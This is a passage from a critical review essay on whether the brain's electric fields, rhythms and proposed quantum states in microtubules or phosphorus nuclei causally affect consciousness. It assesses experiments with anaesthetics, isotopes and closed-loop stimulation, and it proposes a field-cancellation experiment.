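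But spikes that arrive together also have a stronger effect through synapses, because the small voltage changes they cause in a receiving cell add up before they fade. Synchrony would therefore accompany awareness even if the field did nothing, so this evidence can't show whether awareness depends on the field or on synapses.

Unconscious states are also a problem for the argument. Hunt and Jones argue against the idea that synchronised firing binds experience by pointing out that neurons also fire in synchrony during anaesthesia and seizures. This counts equally against their own claim that fields unify experience best where they are strongest and most synchronised. Large, slow waves also cross the cortex in deep sleep, when people usually report little or no experience.

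Field theorists can reply that the field's complexity matters more than its strength, and McFadden expects more complex thinking to go with a more complex field. MacIver reports something similar from EEG recordings. When he and a colleague plotted the signals in three dimensions, awake people produced a roughly spherical cloud of points, which flattened as an anaesthetic took effect. But the field is complex when the activity that generates it is complex, so a theorist who places the mind in neurons would expect the same result.

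## Quantum-brain proposals and the causal test

Other theorists try to explain the mind on a much smaller scale, through quantum states of molecules inside neurons. Every thought involves quantum events in a trivial sense, because all chemistry depends on quantum physics, including the chemistry that opens ion channels. These theorists make the stronger claim that the brain relies on superposition, in which a particle is in a combination of two states at once, or on entanglement, in which several particles share a state that can't be fully described by describing each particle separately.

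### Two proposals, three claims each

The physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff developed the best-known theory, orchestrated objective reduction, or Orch OR. It concerns microtubules, hollow tubes about 25 nanometres wide that form part of a cell's scaffolding. In the theory, many units of tubulin, the protein that makes up the tubes, enter a joint superposition, with each unit in two slightly different positions at once. The superposition then collapses into one definite arrangement, without anyone measuring it, after a time

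*t* = ħ / *E*.

Here ħ is the reduced Planck constant, about 1.05 × 10⁻³⁴ joule-seconds, and *E* is the gravitational energy of separating the two versions of the protein's mass. Superpositions involving more mass collapse sooner. Penrose and Hameroff propose that each collapse is a moment of experience.

*Quantum theories of consciousness* (Ma and Wang, 2026) describes how estimates of the collapse time *t* and the number of tubulins involved have changed. In 1996, Penrose and Hameroff set *t* at 25 milliseconds to match a 40 Hz gamma rhythm, which required about 2 × 10¹⁰ tubulins. In 2014 they began using much shorter times, based on reports of fast vibrations in microtubules. A time of 10⁻⁷ seconds requires about 10¹⁵ tubulins, or one in every ten thousand in the brain. Collapses would then occur ten million times a second, far faster than any EEG rhythm, so they suggested that slower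 rhythms arise as beats between vibrations. Two microtubules vibrating at 10,000,000 and 10,000,040 Hz would drift in and out of step 40 times a second, but only if both frequencies stayed steady to within a few parts per million.

The theory also needs a link between microtubules and neuronal firing. In *A quantum microtubule substrate of consciousness is experimentally supported*, Wiest (2025) suggests that microtubules register a neuron's activity through the calcium that enters the active cell. They could then influence firing by changing the chance that a synapse releases its transmitter.

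The physicist Matthew Fisher worked backwards in *Quantum Cognition* (2015), asking what quantum processing in the brain would require and then looking for molecules that could supply it. He settled on the nucleus of phosphorus. Many nuclei have spin, a quantum property that makes them act like tiny magnets. *Quantum effects in the brain* (2019) explains that nuclei with a spin above one-half also respond to electric fields, which disturb them sooner. Of the elements essential to life, Fisher considers only hydrogen and phosphorus to have the right spin. His proposal has four steps:

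1. An enzyme splits a molecule called pyrophosphate into two phosphate ions, leaving their phosphorus nuclei entangled.
2. The phosphates combine with calcium into clusters, Ca₉(PO₄)₆, known as Posner molecules, which protect the spins from disturbance.
3. Entangled clusters enter different neurons.
4. When the clusters bind to others, they release calcium in both neurons at once, and the two cells release transmitter together.

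Adams and Petruccione (2025), in *Spin quantum computing, spin quantum cognition*, compare this with a design for a quantum computer that stores information in the spins of phosphorus nuclei embedded in silicon. The spin states last a long time there, but a solid chip disturbs them much less than the fluid inside a cell would.

Each proposal combines three claims, which need separate evidence:

| Claim | Orch OR | Fisher's proposal |
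|---|---|---|
| The quantum state exists in living neurons | Vast numbers of tubulins stay in a joint superposition until it collapses | Phosphorus nuclei in different cells stay entangled |
| It changes firing | Collapse alters transmitter release or membrane voltage | Linked clusters release calcium together |
| The change in firing alters cognition | Perception, memory or choice would differ without it | Perception, memory or choice would differ without it |

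A quantum effect could occur in the brain without influencing behaviour. Tubulins might enter and leave a superposition without affecting a single synapse, or its collapse might shift a few spikes that make no difference to what the animal does. A drug that acts on microtubules could also change behaviour even if no superposition ever occurs in them.

### How long a quantum state could last

A superposition survives only while its surroundings carry no record of which state the molecule is in. Water and ions constantly collide with a microtubule, and each collision can create such a record. The resulting loss of superposition is called decoherence. In 2000, Max Tegmark calculated that it would destroy a superposition in a microtubule within about 10⁻¹³ seconds, roughly a ten-billionth of the duration of a spike.

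Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszynski replied in 2002 that Tegmark had analysed the wrong superposition. Khan, Huang and colleagues side with this reply in *Microtubule-Stabilizer Epothilone B Delays Anesthetic-Induced Unconsciousness in Rats* (2024). They explain that Tegmark put the protein's two positions tens of nanometres apart, while Orch OR puts them about a femtometre (10⁻¹⁵ metres) apart. Positions that close together differ less in their effects on the surroundings, so the superposition should survive longer. If the survival time is inversely proportional to the separation, this correction alone makes it about ten million times longer. Hagan and colleagues estimated a survival time of 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds.

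Even the longer of these times is 250 times shorter than the 25 milliseconds the original theory requires. It is more than long enough for the newer version, but that version needs about 50,000 times as many tubulins in the superposition, or 10¹⁵. By Ma and Wang's figures for the whole brain, about ten million neurons contain that many. Larger superpositions generally give their surroundings more chances to disturb them, so an estimate for one microtubule is weak evidence about whether a state of that size could last even 10⁻⁷ seconds.

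Wiest also objects that Tegmark assumed thermal equilibrium, whereas living cells constantly use energy. Some models suggest that a steady supply of energy could make molecules like tubulin vibrate coherently despite the heat. A later analysis based on such a model concluded that body temperature is too *cold* for this to support quantum functions, though Wiest points out that it treated the molecules as one-dimensional chains rather than tubes. Because these conclusions depend so much on the choice of model, measurements matter more than calculations.

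### Energy and light in microtubules

The best measurements come from microtubules in test tubes. Kalra and colleagues (2023) used light to excite tryptophan, a component of tubulin, and measured how far the energy spread between tryptophans. *Self-referential processing as the biological switch between classical and quantum functioning* gives the distance as 6.6 nanometres, falling to 5.6 with the anaesthetic etomidate and 5.8 with isoflurane. Ma and Wang think the 6.6-nanometre distance is hard to explain if the energy only hops at random between neighbouring molecules.

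Babcock and colleagues (2024) found evidence of superradiance in microtubules, in which many molecules share an excitation and emit light faster together than they would separately. The effect grew as the microtubules joined into larger structures.

These experiments undermine the claim that warm proteins can't show any collective quantum effects, but they don't show the state that Orch OR needs. The shared state in both experiments was an excitation of electrons by light, whereas Orch OR's formula for collapse concerns protein mass in two positions at once. The energy in Kalra's experiment spread only about a quarter of the width of a microtubule, and his team attributed the effect of the anaesthetics to a change in how electrical interactions are screened within the protein. *Dimensional convergence at the nanoscale*, which draws on Babcock's results, still argues for directly measuring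 quantum coherence in microtubules and proposes testing whether anaesthetics weaken the shared light emission.

Wiest cites more direct evidence from living people. In 2022, Kerskens and López Pérez reported faint MRI signals in step with the heartbeat, which they attributed to entangled nuclei in the brain's water. The signals weakened when people lost consciousness, and a follow-up study linked them to short-term memory. Warren argued that conventional magnetic interactions between distant nuclei, combined with the pulsing of the brain, could produce the signals. Sleep also changes heartbeat and blood flow, so a link with wakefulness doesn't establish that entanglement is the cause. Ma and Wang report that no independent group has published a replication.

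Early calculations suggested that Fisher's clusters, called Posner molecules, would protect their six phosphorus spins well if they were symmetrical. Later work found that the clusters may tend to take less symmetrical shapes or form different calcium phosphates, and that the spins would disturb one another much sooner than Fisher hoped. According to Ma and Wang, nobody has directly observed entanglement between nuclei in identified Posner molecules, either in a test tube or in an animal.

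### From a quantum state to a spike

Evidence for the second claim comes mainly from Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group. The researchers recorded oscillations at millions to billions of cycles per second in networks of cultured neurons and attributed them to microtubules. Khan and colleagues report that these oscillations correlated with firing better than the membrane voltage did. Like decoding, this correlation can't show which process drives the other.

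The group also directed electromagnetic waves at the cells, tuned to the frequencies at which microtubules resonate, and found that this changed the voltage between neighbouring neurons. That is better evidence than the correlation, but the waves might have acted directly on the membrane or warmed the fluid. Useful controls would be waves of equal power at other frequencies, and cells whose microtubules a drug had dismantled. Even a clean result would show only that microtubule vibrations affect neurons, not that the vibrations involve a superposition, since resonance also occurs in objects that classical physics can explain, such as a wine glass.

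Fisher's proposal links entanglement to neural firing through calcium, which is known to trigger transmitter release, but evidence that entangled clusters release calcium together is missing. Entanglement also can't carry a message from one neuron to another, because nothing done to one particle changes the probabilities of measurement results at the other. It could still make two cells fire together more often than chance, and a third cell that receives input from both might respond to the coincidence.

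### The epothilone experiment

If anaesthetics cause unconsciousness by disrupting quantum states in microtubules, a drug that stabilises microtubules might delay their effect. Khan and colleagues tested this with epothilone B, a cancer drug that enters the brain. They used eight male rats, each serving as its own control. In every session, a rat breathed 4% isoflurane in oxygen, and the researchers turned it on its back. They recorded how long the rat took to lose its righting reflex, which meant failing to get all four paws back on the ground within 30 seconds.

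Each rat had three to six sessions before the drug. It then received 0.75 milligrams of epothilone B per kilogram under the skin and had 8 to 11 more sessions over up to 22 days. Two rats received a second dose after two weeks. At all other sessions, the rats received injections of the solvent alone. The injections came after the reflex test so that stress wouldn't affect it, and the people timing the reflex didn't know which injections contained the drug.

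Seven of the eight rats took longer to lose the reflex after epothilone. The average delay was 69 seconds (95% confidence interval 37 to 109 seconds, *p* = 0.0016), a large effect relative to the variation between rats (Cohen's *d* = 1.9). When the researchers left out eight unusual sessions, all after the drug, the difference was still significant, but the confidence interval fell to 13 to 43 seconds.

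The *p*-value looks too small for this design. In a test that compares each rat with itself, there are 256 ways to swap the "before" and "after" averages of eight rats. Because one rat changed in the opposite direction from the others, at least 4 of those arrangements are as extreme as the observed one, so *p* can't be much below 4/256, or 0.016. The published figure seems to come from a test that treated the two sets of averages as separate groups. The result is still evidence, but weaker than the published *p*-value suggests.

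#### Tolerance to the anaesthetic

A more serious problem is that all the drug sessions came after the control sessions. Rats can become tolerant to isoflurane with repeated exposure, and blinding the researchers doesn't prevent that.

Khan and colleagues tried to estimate how much tolerance could contribute. Before the drug, the time to lose the reflex fell slightly from session to session. But those sessions were 3.1 days apart on average, compared with 2 days afterwards, so they also looked at pairs of earlier sessions that were 2 days apart. These showed a rise of 2.5 seconds a day, or 40 seconds over 16 days, which they considered too little to explain a delay of 69 seconds. But the estimate is very uncertain. Its confidence interval runs from a fall of 10.5 seconds a day to a rise of 14.5, which would add up to 232 seconds over 16 days. The 40-second estimate also lies within the interval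 for the drug's effect once the unusual sessions are removed.

Four other rats had repeated isoflurane but no epothilone. Their time to lose the reflex also rose by 69 seconds between early and late sessions. That took about 70 days, much longer than the main experiment, but the number of sessions was similar, at about 16 per rat compared with 14. After a 41-day break, the researchers tested these rats again at shorter intervals, and the time rose by 4.5 seconds a day, the same rate as in the epothilone rats after their injection. However, an estimate from pairs of sessions two days apart in the undrugged rats suggested that the time fell, though not reliably.

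Tolerance could therefore explain much, perhaps all, of the delay. The experiment lacked a control group of similar rats that received only the solvent on the same schedule.

#### A different result in mice

In a 2025 experiment, *Microtubule-modulating drugs alter sensitivity to isoflurane in mice*, researchers randomly assigned mice to separate drug and saline control groups for at least two weeks. They then raised the isoflurane in small steps to find the concentration at which half of the mice lost the reflex.

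| Drug | Action on microtubules | Concentration with drug | Concentration with saline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epothilone D | Stabilises | 0.75% | 0.97% |
| Paclitaxel | Stabilises | 1.05% | 0.98% |
| Vinblastine | Destabilises | 0.74% | 0.98% |

Epothilone D, a close relative of the drug in the rat experiment, made the mice *easier* to anaesthetise. Vinblastine did too, by almost the same amount, although it destabilises microtubules and epothilone D stabilises them. Paclitaxel made the mice slightly harder to anaesthetise, but it enters the brain poorly.

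Ma and Wang nevertheless say that this study "broadly replicated" the rat result, and *Conscious active inference II* says that it "dramatically confirmed" an interaction between microtubule drugs and isoflurane. An interaction did appear, but Orch OR's supporters had predicted that stabilising microtubules would delay anaesthesia, and here the stabiliser epothilone D brought it on sooner. The experiments differed in species, dose and length of treatment, any of which might explain the conflict. Until someone explains it, the two results together don't support the prediction.

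### Why a microtubule drug can't isolate a quantum role

Even if a better experiment confirmed the delay, the result would not favour a quantum explanation, because microtubules have several ordinary functions. They carry proteins and transmitters to the synapses, help to maintain the cell's shape, and take part in the changes that store memories. A drug that alters microtubules for days could affect all of these. In Woodward's terms, it could affect behaviour by many routes that bypass any quantum state.

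Khan and colleagues accept that disrupted transport could weaken synapses and contribute to unconsciousness. They reply that isoflurane's known effects on synapses work through other targets, such as the protein syntaxin 1A and the mitochondria, which makes a direct effect on consciousness more plausible. But epothilone could change an animal's response to isoflurane even if isoflurane never acted through microtubules. For instance, epothilone could alter how many receptors reach the synapses, which would change the effect of a given dose of isoflurane. It might also slow a rat's breathing, so that the rat took in the gas more slowly. Slower breathing is a particular problem for the rat experiment because it measured how long the animals took to lose consciousness at a high concentration.

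*Quantum-Inspired and Non-Classical Approaches to Consciousness* cites another objection, made by Baars and Edelman, that microtubules also occur in plant cells and in brain regions not associated with conscious content. Wiest sees this as an advantage, since anaesthetic gases also stop the movements of plants and single-celled organisms. But the gases may only be disrupting some basic machinery that all cells share.

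### Changing the nucleus and leaving the chemistry alone

Isotopes allow a much cleaner intervention. Isotopes of an element have the same number of protons and electrons, so their chemistry is almost identical, but they have different numbers of neutrons, which changes their mass and can change their nuclear spin. If swapping one isotope for another changed behaviour, and the difference in mass couldn't explain it, the likely cause would be nuclear spin.

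#### Xenon

Xenon is an anaesthetic gas that doesn't react chemically in the body. In *Nuclear Spin Attenuates the Anesthetic Potency of Xenon Isotopes in Mice*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2018) randomly divided 80 male mice into four groups and gave each group a different xenon isotope. Xenon is too weak to test easily on its own, so the mice also breathed 0.5% isoflurane. The researchers measured the concentration of xenon at which half the mice lost the righting reflex, then used it to calculate the concentration needed without isoflurane.

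| Isotope | Nuclear spin | With 0.5% isoflurane (measured) | Xenon alone (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xenon-129 | 1/2 | 23 ± 7% | 105 ± 7% |
| Xenon-131 | 3/2 | 22 ± 5% | 99 ± 5% |
| Xenon-132 | 0 | 15 ± 4% | 70 ± 4% |
| Xenon-134 | 0 | 16 ± 5% | 72 ± 5% |

Mice needed nearly half as much again of the isotopes with spin, which makes those isotopes about 30% less potent.

Mass is unlikely to explain the difference in potency. *Testing the Conjecture That Quantum Processes Create Conscious Experience* notes that xenon-131 and xenon-132 differ in mass by less than 1%. The step from xenon-132 to xenon-134 is twice as large, yet it made almost no difference to potency. Still, the two isotopes with spin were also the lightest two tested. Testing xenon-130 would separate the two explanations, because it has no spin and its mass lies between those of the two isotopes with spin. If spin is responsible,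 xenon-130 should be as potent as xenon-132.

The calculated figures need more caution. The 105% given for xenon-129 is impossible at normal pressure, since a gas can't make up more than 100% of the air. The margins of error are also too small. Scaling the measurement from 15% to 70% multiplies it by more than four, so a margin of 4 points should grow to about 19, but the published margin is still 4.

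The same figures imply that isoflurane supplied nearly 80% of the anaesthetic effect in every group. If the effects of the two gases simply add up, a group that received 10% too little isoflurane would need about 20% xenon instead of 15%, an increase that would account for most of the reported difference. There is no sign that this happened, and it would have had to happen in both groups given isotopes with spin. But small differences between groups, in the isoflurane or in the mice, could look like a large difference between isotopes.

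Independent replication is therefore essential, but none seems to have appeared. Wang and Ozturk (2026), in *Xenon Anesthesia and Nuclear Spin Effects in Chiral Systems*, offer a new explanation of the finding but cite no replication, and they say that everything depends on whether the finding is valid and reproducible.

If the effect is real, it could have several causes. Li and colleagues suggest that xenon with spin takes part in conscious processing and so partly counteracts its own anaesthetic effect. *Radical pairs may play a role in xenon-induced general anesthesia* proposes that the xenon nucleus influences a pair of electrons with linked spins, which changes the products of a chemical reaction. Wang and Ozturk point out that nobody has found such pairs where anaesthetics bind.

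Wang and Ozturk's own explanation relies on many biological molecules being "chiral": they come in left- and right-handed forms, and living things mostly use one. Electrons with one direction of spin pass through such molecules more easily, and Wang and Ozturk suggest that a xenon nucleus could be affected in a similar way as the atom enters a membrane or receptor. Their model reproduces the rise in the required concentration when the two directions of spin differ in energy by 50 thousandths of an electronvolt. The effect disappears below about 20 thousandths, and it reverses if the spins relax more slowly inside the target than outside. The model shows that the mechanism is possible, but nobody has measured these quantities for xenon in nerve tissue.

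In Wang and Ozturk's account, spin affects how much xenon reaches its target, where the xenon acts as an ordinary drug, so the brain needs no long-lasting quantum state. A healthy brain also contains almost no xenon, so a confirmed effect would show that the spin of a foreign atom can influence anaesthesia, but not that the brain uses nuclear spins to think. Wang and Ozturk suggest testing the isotopes on isolated receptors. If the same difference appeared there, it could be explained without invoking consciousness.

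#### Lithium and calcium

Lithium, a treatment for bipolar disorder, has two stable isotopes, lithium-6 with a spin of 1 and lithium-7 with a spin of 3/2. Ma and Wang cite a 2020 experiment by Ettenberg, Fisher and colleagues in which the isotopes had different effects on animals made hyperactive with ketamine to model mania. *Magnetic field effects in biology* suggests that pairs of electrons with linked spins could explain this result too.

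Mass is a much more serious rival explanation here. Lithium-7 is about 17% heavier than lithium-6, which can slow a chemical bond's vibrations by up to 8%. In a 2023 test-tube study, the isotopes had slightly different effects on how calcium phosphate forms, and the researchers attributed this to vibrational energy, which depends on mass. Lithium has no stable isotope without spin to compare them with. The behavioural difference therefore can't yet count as evidence for Fisher's proposal, and Ma and Wang call for several laboratories to try to replicate it.

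Chen and colleagues (2020) tested calcium, the other main ingredient of Posner molecules. They injected a calcium-binding substance into a fluid-filled cavity in the brains of anaesthetised mice, which deepened the anaesthesia. Adding calcium reversed this, and the effects of calcium-43, which has spin, did not differ significantly from those of calcium-40, which has none. This counts against the prediction that calcium's spin would matter. It is weaker evidence against Fisher's whole proposal, because the injected calcium may have acted directly on neurons before much of it entered any clusters, and a non-significant result doesn't rule out a difference.

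The most direct test would replace the phosphorus itself with an isotope that has no spin. Unfortunately, phosphorus has only one stable isotope.

### Wiest's answer to epiphenomenalism

Michael Wiest, whose laboratory ran the epothilone experiment, argues that a quantum theory also solves "the epiphenomenalism problem". He uses the word in the philosophers' sense, for consciousness without physical effects. He is mainly concerned with evolution. If experience has no effects, natural selection can't have favoured it, and it becomes a coincidence that fire hurts and ripe fruit tastes good. His argument runs roughly as follows:

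1. A conscious experience is a unified whole, and conscious states affect behaviour as wholes.
2. In classical physics, the behaviour of any whole follows from local interactions between its parts. The whole can be left out of the description, so it has no effects of its own.
3. An entangled state is a whole that can't be reduced to its parts, and it has measurable effects.
4. If a conscious experience corresponds to the collapse of such a state, the conscious state can have effects that no collection of separate parts could have, and evolution could select for it.

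The second step is the weakest. A whole can have effects even if it depends entirely on its parts and the system can be described without mentioning it. Wiest gives the example of a tornado, which he says has no effects as a whole because the air molecules produce them all. But if someone could stop the tornado, the houses in its path would survive. Similarly, in Woodward's example, researchers can set the voltage across a neuron's membrane and watch the ion channels respond.

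The fourth step doesn't give experience any effects either. Wiest rules out causal interaction between mental and physical properties, so the physical side of the entangled state can produce all of the state's effects. He replies that, in his theory, matter always has a mental side, so such a physical state couldn't occur without experience. This follows from a postulate he has added, and he concedes that we may still be able to conceive of the same physical state without experience. A theorist who thinks that experience belongs to patterns of firing could add a similar postulate. Wiest would object that those patterns aren't real wholes, but that objection relies on the second step again.

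Ma and Wang are more sympathetic. They credit Wiest with strengthening the philosophical case for Orch OR, but note that his account depends on substantial metaphysical assumptions. Wiest also leaves aside the worry, raised by Libet's timing results, that consciousness comes too late to control actions.

Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only why a quantum state would be a convenient place to locate consciousness. It would still take experiments to find out whether neurons contain such a state and whether it changes their firing.

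## Designing an experiment that would decide

Few of the experiments so far have removed one physical process from a working brain while leaving its causes in place. To settle whether a signal matters, researchers would have to do that, then restore the process, first at the right time and then at the wrong time. The theta field of the rodent hippocampus is a good test case because, at about 4 V/m, it is one of the stronger fields in a healthy brain, and because driving theta too fast impairs mice's memory in a maze task with a delay.

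### Cancel, restore, shift

1. *Name the process, the rival cause and the outcome.* Here the process is the theta-frequency field at the membranes of the hippocampus's output cells. The rival is the synaptic input that reaches those cells at the same time. The outcome is the share of correct turns after a 10-second delay, and the researchers say beforehand that they care about a change of three percentage points or more.
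2. *Cancel the process and keep measuring the rival.* An applied current opposes the field at the output cells, while electrodes upstream check that the cells supplying the input fire as they did before. The output cells' own spikes must stay free to change, because the field could only affect the animal's choice through them.
3. *Restore the process artificially.* The researchers replace the missing field with a synthetic theta wave of normal strength and timing. If the current did harm for some unrelated reason, memory should stay poor.
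4. *Shift only the timing or pattern.* The synthetic wave keeps its strength but arrives half a cycle late.
5. *Before testing any animals, write down which results would count against each side.*

For a field, steps 2 to 4 are settings of a single device. If *F* is the natural field and *T* is the field the researchers want the cells to experience, the device has to add

*A* = *T* − *F*.

Cancelling the natural field means *T* = 0, so *A* = −*F*. Restoring an exact copy would mean *T* = *F*, so the device would add nothing and the trial would be an ordinary one. A synthetic wave avoids this because it lacks the natural field's irregularities. A half-cycle shift means *T* = −*F*, which takes twice as much current as cancelling, so any harm from the current could double too. Adding the same doubled current in step with the natural field would help separate that harm from the effect of the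 shift.

If memory falls when the field is cancelled, recovers with the synthetic wave and falls again when the wave is late, it would be hard to call the field a side-effect. If memory falls and doesn't recover, either the current disrupted something else or the synthetic wave lacks a feature that matters. If cancelling the field makes no difference but the late wave impairs memory, the cells respond to a mistimed field but don't need the natural one.

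Harm from the late wave would refute the non-causal view as Van Bree and colleagues describe it, because that view predicts that *any* selective change to the brain's own fields would leave cognition and behaviour unchanged. A sceptic who claims only that the natural field contributes nothing could still accept the result.

Jalaldoust and Zabeh imagine two neuroscientists with different tasks. Earl, who thinks waves matter, has to intervene on the wave. John, who thinks they don't, has to record every common cause of the wave and the behaviour, which is impossible in practice. But John doesn't need to attempt this, because Earl's experiment would also support him if it was precise enough to rule out any effect large enough to matter.

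| Process | Intervention | Held fixed | Result if it matters | Result if it is a side-effect | Does the method exist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rhythm | Move spikes to another phase, or make them irregular | Number of spikes and of active cells | Performance changes | Change smaller than the stated margin | Partly: timed pulses work, but spike numbers may change |
| Brain's own field | Cancel it at chosen cells, then restore or delay it | Synaptic input to those cells | Spike timing and performance change | Performance change smaller than the margin | In slices, but not yet in a behaving animal |
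| Quantum state | Swap an isotope with nuclear spin for one without | Chemistry, dose and, as nearly as possible, mass | Behaviour follows spin | Behaviour doesn't follow spin | For xenon and calcium, but not for phosphorus or microtubules |

An experiment on the rhythm has to hold the number of spikes fixed, since their timing is the pattern under test. Most of the design can't be carried out for quantum states, because phosphorus has no spinless isotope to swap in and no known drug acts only on a superposition in a microtubule.

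### Shifting a rhythm

McNamara, Rothwell and Sharott (2022), in *Stable, interactive modulation of neuronal oscillations produced through brain-machine equilibrium*, came close to carrying out the shift step in moving animals. They used rats with a brain lesion that mimics Parkinson's disease and produces an exaggerated rhythm at 35–40 Hz, which researchers in that field call beta. A circuit tracked the rhythm at the surface of the cortex and, at a chosen phase of each cycle, sent small electrical pulses to the globus pallidus, a deep structure that helps generate the rhythm. Pulses at the most effective phase raised the rhythm's power by about 80%, while pulses at roughly the opposite phase cut it by about a quarter.

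Seven rats then ran along a track. All seven were slower when the pulses amplified beta than when they suppressed it, because the rats walked more and bounded less.

McNamara and colleagues also replayed recorded trains of pulses regardless of the rhythm's phase. Both the "amplifying" and the "suppressing" trains now raised beta power by similar amounts, so the opposite effects had depended on phase. This control was for beta power, however. For running speed, the researchers compared the two phase-locked conditions, and the amplifying one delivered about 26 pulses a second, compared with 21 in the suppressing one. The extra pulses might have slowed the rats. Replaying the trains while the animals ran would test this, and recording single neurons would show whether the number of spikes had also changed.

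Suppression also makes a rhythm harder to track. In the amplifying condition, 73% of pulses landed within a quarter of a cycle of their target. In the suppressing condition, only 46% did, less than the 50% expected from pulses sent at random.

Myatt, Toth and colleagues (2026), in *Modulation of motor cortical theta and gamma oscillations*, used the same tracking method with light pulses in awake mice. They could strengthen or weaken theta by driving either excitatory or inhibitory cells, with the best phases a quarter of a cycle apart. Replayed pulses again failed to reproduce the effect. These results concern the strength of the rhythm, so the next step would be to repeat the experiment during a task that might depend on theta.

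#### Alpha in people

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Alpha oscillatory activity causally linked to working memory retention*, gave 39 people 0.8-second bursts of tACS while they held items in memory. The bursts were either in step with the person's own alpha rhythm or half a cycle out. In the first three blocks, people gave fewer correct answers per second with the out-of-step current (Cohen's *d* = 0.35, one-tailed *p* = 0.036), though neither accuracy nor speed differed significantly alone. In the next three blocks, the out-of-step current still reduced alpha power, but the difference in memory performance disappeared. Chen and colleagues conclude that alpha helps to retain memories. If it does, the deficit should have lasted as long as the drop in alpha, unless people had learned to compensate.

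Haslacher, Cavallo and colleagues (2024), in *Working memory enhancement using real-time phase-tuned transcranial alternating current stimulation*, tested six lags between the current and alpha in 21 people. Accuracy depended on the lag (*p* = 0.035) and improved most at 330 degrees. Accuracy did not depend on the lag in 25 other people who received equivalent stimulation on the forehead. The forehead group is a sensible check on whether sensations from the skin explain the effect, but finding an effect in one group and not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ.

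To keep the EEG readable, the researchers used a current that alternated 8,000 times a second and whose strength rose and fell at the alpha frequency, according to the review *Combined Use of Electroencephalography and Transcranial Electrical Stimulation*. The review adds that the best lag varied from person to person. A neuron's membrane is too slow to follow 8,000 cycles a second, so this current probably acts on cells quite differently from a natural alpha field. The result is therefore evidence that the stimulation's timing relative to alpha matters, but weaker evidence about what alpha does without stimulation.

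### Cancelling the field in a behaving animal

Field cancellation has gone furthest in slices, where feedback circuits have already opposed the tissue's own field. Subramanian, Chiang and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling the local extracellular electric field can suppress the generation and propagation of seizures*, used a drug to provoke seizures in slices of hippocampus. A clamp kept the voltage at the seizures' starting point equal to that of the surrounding bath, using currents of only 70 to 250 billionths of an ampere. Seizures stopped throughout the slice and returned as soon as the clamp was switched off.

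The electrode at the clamped site would read zero whatever the cells there were doing, because the circuit forces it to. The better evidence is that no seizures reached an electrode at the other end. But the cells at the source had apparently stopped bursting, which would also have stopped their synaptic output. The clamp might have removed a field that the seizure needed, or its current might have suppressed the cells directly. Replaying the same current at the wrong times, as McNamara and colleagues did with their pulses, would help to distinguish these two explanations. Zero voltage at a point also doesn't rule out a field there, because the voltage can still have a slope.

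In *Suppression of Electric Field Coupled Epileptic Activity Using a Perforated Carbon NanoTube Film*, Levi, Chiang and Durand (2025) tried to short-circuit the field without electronics by sliding a highly conductive film into a cut between two regions of the hippocampus. Seizures stopped crossing the cut in all three slices tested, and crossed again after the researchers removed the film. The film has holes that should let chemicals through, so a chemical explanation is less likely than it is with a solid barrier. However, because the method requires cutting the tissue, it can't show what the field does in an intact circuit.

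#### Sensing while stimulating

A device that cancels a field has to measure it while passing current through the same tissue. With tACS, the applied signal is several orders of magnitude larger than the EEG and overlaps it in space and time, as *Transient Amplitude Modulation of Alpha-Band Oscillations by Short-Time Intermittent Closed-Loop tACS* explains.

Electrodes inside the brain have a milder version of the problem. Blade, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *NORA*, built an 8-gram wireless device that records and stimulates in freely moving rats through separate circuits. In one anaesthetised rat, pulses of 100 microamps left an artifact of 4.3 millivolts. After the researchers subtracted the average artifact, about 0.64 millivolts remained, several times the size of a typical spike recorded outside a cell. The clamp's currents were at least 400 times smaller, so they should leave a smaller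 artifact. But they followed the field itself, so there would be no fixed artifact to subtract. Closed-loop control is a future aim for the NORA device.

A sensor that reads voltage with light could help. In *NEMO* (2026), the artifact from a pulse decayed with a time constant of 0.073 milliseconds, compared with 8.2 milliseconds for a conventional amplifier. At those rates, the optical artifact would fall to 1% of its size in about a third of a millisecond, while the conventional one would take about 38 milliseconds, longer than a whole gamma cycle. The faster decay helps more with brief pulses than with a cancelling current, which runs continuously.

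Speed matters too. If the opposing field has the right strength but arrives *d* seconds late, the fraction of a rhythm of frequency *f* that remains is

2 |sin(π*fd*)|.

If the cancelling field lagged by 5 milliseconds, a quarter of an 8 Hz theta field would remain, and a 40 Hz gamma field would be 18% stronger than with no cancellation. McNamara and colleagues note that ordinary filters often lag by half a cycle or more. A lag of exactly half a cycle would double the field. Their algorithm estimates phase without a filter delay, but it only sends pulses at chosen phases, whereas a canceller would have to reproduce the whole waveform.

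#### Matching the field's shape

The strength of a natural field is easier to match than its shape. *A historical review of ephaptic field research* cites head models of 401 people in which scalp stimulation produced fields about as strong as the brain's own. But natural fields can change direction between layers of cells less than a millimetre apart, and a pair of distant electrodes can't reproduce that.

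*Electric field suppression of epileptiform activity in hippocampal slices* (1996) reports that an applied field suppressed epileptic activity in 31 of 33 slices, but the result depended strongly on the field's orientation relative to the cells. The hippocampus is curved, so no straight field can line up with all its cells. *In vivo modulation of hippocampal epileptiform activity with radial electric fields* (2003) describes an early attempt to deal with this in living rats, using an electrode placed along the hippocampus to produce a field that spread outwards in all directions.

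The researchers therefore need to know what fraction of the field they have removed at the cells that matter:

*c* = 1 − (remaining field / natural field),

with both fields measured along the cells' long axis. The electrodes that measure *c* shouldn't be the ones that control the device, which will read close to zero even if the field a little further away has grown.

#### Unwanted effects on other cells

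A current that cancels the field at one cell also adds a field at others. In the simulations in *Non-vectorial integration of intersectional short-pulse stimulation enables enhanced deep brain modulation*, a strong enough field started spikes far out along the axon, and these travelled back to the cell body even though the field was still suppressing it.

Recording from the cells that supply the input can reveal some of these unintended effects. If those cells change their firing as soon as the current starts, the current has probably reached them directly. If they change only after the output cells do, the change may have travelled round the circuit, which would make it a real effect of cancelling the field rather than a confound. Another control is to apply the same current at right angles to the target cells, which should affect them little but may still affect passing axons.

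#### Experiments under way

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) has funded Dominique Durand's laboratory to build a clamp for living animals. NIH's *Seizure control by electric field control* lists this as one of four aims of a rodent project that ran from 2021 to June 2026. A second grant, described in NIH's *Cellular and Neural Network Mechanism of Transcranial Electric Stimulation*, ran until August 2026 and covers how ephaptic coupling contributes to the effect of scalp stimulation on brain rhythms. No results from a clamp in a living animal seem to have appeared. The first project aims to prevent seizures, so even a success would leave the question about memory open, though it would provide the tool needed to test it.

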